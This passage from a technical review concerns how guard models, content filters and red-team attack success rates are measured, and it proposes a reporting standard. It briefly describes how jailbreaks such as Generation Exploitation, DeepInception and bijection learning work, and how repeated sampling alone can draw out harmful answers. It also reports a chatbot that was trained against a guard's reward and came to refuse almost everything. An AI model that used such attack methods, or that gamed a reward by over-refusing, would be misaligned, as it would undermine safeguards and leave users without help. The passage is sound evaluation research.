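Both rows describe the same run, but the system looks like a capable detector in the first and appears to do almost nothing in the second. Quoting the recall from the first row with the false-positive rate from the second would describe a system whose human reviewers block every malicious referral and release every harmless one. That is possible in principle, but people would have to read more than two-thirds of the traffic.

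The 1.51% is also a poor measure of the detector. It comes from 23 harmless texts, and a separate check blocked all of them. That check was meant for the model's output, but the system had run it on the start of the input. One of the 23 was a question about how to reset a forgotten password.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then added a language model to review some of the referrals. It blocked 1,492 of them and released none. If referrals count as flags, recall and the false-positive rate did not change. If only blocks count, recall rose from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false-positive rate from 1.51% to 4.73%. Neither pair of rates includes the share of texts waiting for human review, which fell from 68.5% to 38.6% and may be what an operator cares about most.

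The size of the queue also depends on how much of the traffic is malicious. About 70% of the test texts were malicious. Without the reviewing model, the system referred 94% of the malicious texts and 10% of the harmless ones. If those rates held for traffic with one malicious text in a thousand, the system would refer about 10% of all texts, and reviewers would read about 108 harmless texts for each malicious one. As with abstention in general, the value of a referral depends on how the text is then handled.

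The decision could also go to the user. Asking the user to confirm an unusual action may help when a third party has planted the instruction, but it does not protect against harmful requests from the user.

A classifier that monitors an agent can also send its verdict back so that the agent can try something else. Mou and colleagues compared this with stopping the task, using GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo. When a flag ended the task, attacks succeeded 0.95% of the time and the agent completed 20.8% of its legitimate tasks. When the agent received TS-Guard's reasoning and carried on, attacks succeeded 1.16% of the time and it completed 42.8%. The set-up that stopped the task also included a separate input filter, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a false alarm disrupts legitimate work much less when the agent can try again than when the task ends.

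### Why misses and false alarms belong together

A score that leaves out false alarms rewards a guard for blocking everything. The Qwen team saw a similar effect when they used their guard to train a chatbot. The chatbot earned a reward only if the guard labelled its output "safe", so "controversial" counted as not safe. After training, a separate guard, WildGuard, rated 100% of the chatbot's answers safe, up from 64.7%, but the chatbot's refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. Training with a second reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, resulted in 98.1% safe answers and a refusal rate of 5.3%.

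F1 partly accounts for false alarms, but it can hide which kind of error a guard makes. Wu and colleagues compared the miss rates and false-positive rates of all 18 guards on prompts, on final responses and on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. On reasoning, LlamaGuard-2 and the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard-3 had similar F1 scores (63.7% and 63.1%), but LlamaGuard-2 flagged far too much safe text and LlamaGuard-3 missed far too much unsafe text. Since 46% of the reasoning samples were unsafe, a guard that flagged every sample would have had an F1 of 63.0%.

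The ShieldGemma guards in the comparison also had many more false alarms than misses, while WildGuard, NemotronGuard and GPTSafeGuard had many more misses than false alarms. Only a few guards kept both low. One of them, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At the base rate used earlier, one harmful input in a thousand, a busy service would still get many false alarms, and only about 1% of PolyGuard-8B's flags would be right.

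Image filters show the same pattern. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the report on Google's image filter of the same name, gives results for each policy separately. On violence, GPT-4o mini caught every violating image, but only 40.2% of the images it flagged were violations. About 32% of the test images broke the policy, so it must have flagged roughly 70% of the images that didn't. ShieldGemma 2 caught 90.4% of the violating images and flagged about 10% of the rest.

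ShieldGemma 2 returns a score from 0 to 1 and has no middle verdict. Operators set a threshold for each policy, which gives them finer control than a choice between strict and loose. The published results use the threshold that worked best, much as Qwen3Guard's average uses the better mapping. The advantage was small here, since F1 fell by only 0.8% with plain yes-or-no answers.

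## Reviews of reporting practice and what a full report should contain

Disputes about what counts as a success also affect red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system on purpose to find its failures. Chatbot testers usually report the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer on at least one attempt. Several recent reviews examine how testers calculate and compare these rates for jailbreaks, and most of the problems they found also apply to top-k scores.

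### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They draw a parallel with medical trials, where a new drug is not shown to be better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

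One of their examples fails the first condition. A 2023 study reported that a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It collected 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chose the most promising one. The older method got only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The two rates therefore don't show which method is more effective.

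Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best reached 88% on this model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an answer is harmful), but repeating an unmodified request may work about as well as some elaborate jailbreaks.

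Judge errors can also violate the second condition. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to half of all attacks, and a judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. For the first chatbot, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate is 60%, which is 14 points higher even though the chatbots are equally safe.

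The requests may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests from the earlier comparison that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might in seven, and would not in two.

Top-k scores can fail either condition. A top-1 score for one defence and a top-5 score for another estimate different quantities. Two top-5 scores estimate the same quantity, but poorly if the attack stopped as soon as the model's top prediction was wrong.

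### How repeated attempts raise a rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of a attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^a.

The table shows how quickly this grows when p is 1%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to predict the success rate after k attempts, because some requests are easier than others. Suppose half of the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts at each request, only 43% of the requests have succeeded, compared with 63% if every request succeeded 1% of the time.

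This explains what Chouldechova and colleagues found when they repeated part of the 2023 study. At most settings, about 20% of single responses were harmful. Making the responses more random hardly changed that share, but it increased the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 49 attempts. More requests had gone from almost no chance of a harmful response to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

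A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, 100 failed attempts per request will produce at least one false success for 63% of requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with written criteria. An informal reading of the answers suggested a rate of about 42%, so repetition did produce harmful answers, but the rate from the refusal-phrase check was more than twice as high.

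The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, with a method that rewrites the request. Rewriting had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it was allowed up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception was allowed one. When each was allowed at most five, DeepInception had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

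An image classifier without random elements always gives the same answer for the same picture, so the attacker has to alter the picture differently on each attempt. If each alteration depends on the results of earlier ones, the attempts aren't independent and the formula gives only a rough estimate.

### Why attempts need their own symbol

Papers on jailbreaks often use k or K for the number of attempts, while the top-k miss rule uses k for the number of labels. Extra attempts help the attacker, but extra labels help the classifier. Suppose each altered picture independently has a 20% chance of pushing the true label out of first place and a 2% chance of pushing it out of the top five. "ASR@5" would be 2% if it meant five labels and one attempt, but 67% if it meant one label and five attempts.

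"Top-1" is just as ambiguous. For a classifier, it refers to the first guess, but Chouldechova and colleagues use it for success on any one of several attempts, and they note that another paper uses it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak template. Nguyen and colleagues list "top-k" among their chatbot settings, where it limits how many of the most likely next words the model may choose from. A report on a classifier should therefore use k only for the number of labels and another letter, such as a, for the number of attempts.

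### Best, average and combined results

A tester who tries many versions of an attack but reports only the best one gives readers incomplete results. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 versions of bijection learning, a jailbreak that teaches the model a code and then makes the harmful request in that code. On one model, Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 81% of 100 requests and the average across versions was 16%, but every request succeeded with at least one version.

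Maple and colleagues want papers to include all three figures. Subtracting the combined figure from 100% gives the equivalent of worst-case accuracy, which here is zero.

### What a test without failures can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either p or p/2, and a tester wants to know which. A clean result on n independent prompts is less likely at the higher rate, by a factor of

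[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1%, the factor is 0.07, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate. If p is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the result is very weak evidence.

Kaur also finds that a clean result can carry more evidence than a single observed failure, 1.4 times as much for 520 prompts and a p of 1%. In that case, the higher rate would produce about five harmful answers and the lower rate about three, so a single harmful answer is also evidence for the lower rate.

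The paper applies such calculations to eight sets of test prompts. If safety work cut a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of detecting the difference would range from 14.9% to 59.3% across the sets, with AdvBench at 22.6%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model. The sets at both ends of the range don't try to draw out harmful answers. One uses safe prompts to test for needless refusals, and the other has multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore reflect the size of each set, not its quality.

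Showing that a single model's harm rate is below some threshold takes fewer prompts when the threshold is higher. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful responses to 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large. But a model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time.

These calculations assume independent prompts, but many test prompts are variations on one another. If they come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, AdvBench's 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones.

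Kaur also reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

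An attack's failure means little unless the attack would have worked on a weaker system. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure lowers those odds by only a third. For a top-5 test, a natural check is to run the same attack on an undefended classifier. If the attack can't push the true label out of the top five there either, its failure against the defence is very weak evidence that the defence works.

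### Whether guidelines and standards mention top-k

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, had already recommended testing attacks on undefended classifiers, as part of a long checklist for people who propose defences. They also ask testers to:

- state whether attacks are targeted or untargeted;
- report accuracy without an attack;
- show the trade-off between accuracy and rejections if the defence can abstain;
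- count an input as resisted only if every attack on it fails.

They note that papers disagree on whether to include inputs that the model misclassifies before the attack. They warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

The checklist mentions top-k only when describing attackers who can see the scores of the k highest-ranked labels. One of its checks needs adjusting for top-k accuracy. An attacker who can change every colour value by half its range can turn any picture plain grey, so if accuracy stays above random guessing, the attack isn't working properly. With 16 equally common classes, random guessing gives 6% accuracy at top-1 but 31% at top-5.

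Later reviews suggest that advice alone did not solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined published defences and argued that a convincing claim requires testing the defence against a strong attack designed for it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still found inconsistent metrics, unequal computing budgets and attack software that nobody had checked against the original code.

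ISO/IEC TS 4213 is an international specification for testing classifiers. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023). Its measures for classifiers with more than two classes include accuracy and several kinds of averaged F1, but not top-k accuracy. It recommends comparing results with trivial baselines, such as a classifier that always gives the most common label, and requires testers to justify how they average over classes. ISO confirmed the specification in 2025 but has marked it for revision.

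NIST's recent work concerns language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, NIST acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. A companion NIST report uses statistical models to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

### A reporting standard

None of the checklists above has a rule for top-k scores, but their advice covers much of what a report on them needs. In the table, "advice" marks items that at least one source recommends, "adapted" marks items that extend a source's advice to top-k scores, and "inferred" marks items that follow from the evidence in earlier sections.

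| What to report | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 robust accuracy beside every top-k figure | A system that acts on its first guess gains nothing from the others | Inferred |
| k and the number of classes | Five guesses are worth far more with 16 classes than with 1,000 | Inferred |
| The chance level | Part of a top-k score may be luck | Adapted |
| The share of inputs at each true-label rank, counted from 1 | Readers can work out the score for any k | Adapted |
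| The rule the attack optimised, and its results on an undefended classifier | An attack built for top-1 can overstate top-5 accuracy | Adapted |
| Which inputs form the denominator, and how many attempts each one faced | Both can change the rate without any change in the classifier | Advice |
| Confidence intervals | A small test can't support fine distinctions | Advice |
| k, fixed before testing | The tester can't pick the most flattering value afterwards | Adapted |
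| For filters: recall under attack at a fixed false-positive rate on harmless inputs | A filter can catch more attacks just by flagging more of everything | Adapted |
| For filters: results for each harm category | A good average can hide a weak category | Advice |
| For filters: the shares blocked, passed and referred | Whether a referral stops an attack depends on the reviewer | Inferred |

The chance level is one of the trivial baselines that the ISO specification recommends. Reporting the rank distribution extends to k a recommendation that Maple and colleagues make for versions of an attack. When an input faces several attacks or attempts, the report should record the worst rank, which follows the 2019 checklist's advice to count an input as resisted only if every attack fails. The item on attack objectives extends the same checklist's advice to adapt the attack's objective to the defence.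 The filter's fixed false-positive rate is one point on the trade-off curve that Carlini and colleagues request for defences that abstain.

Kaur recommends exact confidence intervals, a separate report for each harm category, and public registration of the test's design before anyone decides whether to deploy the model. Fixing k in advance is a small part of such a registration. Several of the reviews give the advice on denominators and attempts, and Nguyen and colleagues add that the unmodified request should get as many attempts as the attack.

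### The standard filled in for one filter

A hypothetical picture filter has 12 content policies. It blocks a picture if the highest policy score is above one threshold, and refers it to a moderator if that score is above a second, lower threshold. The moderator sees the three policies with the highest scores. The operator set the blocking threshold on a separate sample so that the filter would block 1% of harmless pictures.

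| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| k and number of classes | k = 3 of 12, chosen before the test because moderators see three suggestions |
| Chance level | 8% at top-1 and 25% at top-3, for a fixed list |
| Harmful pictures | 1,200 (100 per policy), including those misclassified before the attack |
| Harmless pictures | 10,000 ordinary uploads, not attacked |
| Attack objectives | Push the true policy out of first place; push it out of the top three; lower the highest policy score |
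| Attempts | 20 per picture for each objective; one success is enough |
| Same attacks on an undefended classifier | Top-1 accuracy 0%, top-3 accuracy 3% |
| Accuracy without attack | Top-1 93%, top-3 98% |
| Top-1 robust accuracy | 54% (95% interval 51% to 57%) |
| Top-3 robust accuracy | 71% (68% to 74%) |
| Share at each rank from 1 to 12 | 54, 11, 6, 7, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1% |
| Attacked harmful pictures | 62% blocked (59% to 65%), 18% referred, 20% passed |
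| Harmless pictures | 1.1% blocked (0.9% to 1.3%), 2.0% referred, 96.9% passed |
| Recall by policy, counting only blocks | From 41% for weapons (31% to 51%) to 83% for nudity (74% to 90%); the full report lists all 12 |

The filter's top-1 robust accuracy is 54%, but it blocks 62% of attacked harmful pictures because it can still block a picture it assigns to the wrong policy.

Robust accuracy also depends on the denominator. If the tester had left out the 7% of harmful pictures that the classifier got wrong before any attack, top-1 robust accuracy would have been 58% instead of 54%. The robust accuracies for values of k other than 1 and 3 may be too high, because the tester ran no attacks designed for those values.

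### Which figure to quote

A report with this many numbers is easy to quote selectively. The filter's maker could advertise the 71% top-3 accuracy, or add the referrals to the blocks and claim to stop 80% of attacks. Testers can guard against this by naming one headline result for the intended use when they fix k, before they see any results. A single combined score wouldn't help because, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, it would hide what each part contributed.

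| Use | Headline |
|---|---|
| A system acts on the first guess | Top-1 robust accuracy |
| A person reads a list of k suggestions | Top-k robust accuracy for that k, with the number of classes |
| A filter blocks harmful inputs | Recall under attack, together with the false-positive rate on harmless inputs |
| A researcher compares two attacks | Both success rates under the same success rule and number of attempts |
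| A developer claims that a severe harm is very rare | The upper confidence limit for that harm category |

For the hypothetical filter, the headline result would be that it blocks 62% of attacked harmful pictures and 1.1% of harmless ones. The maker could still advertise 80%, but readers of the full table could see that this figure includes pictures a moderator had not yet judged.

A platform mainly worried about weapons should quote the 41% for that policy instead of the average. Even if the filter had blocked all 100 attacked weapons pictures, the test could not have shown that such misses are very rare, because the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would still have been about 3%.
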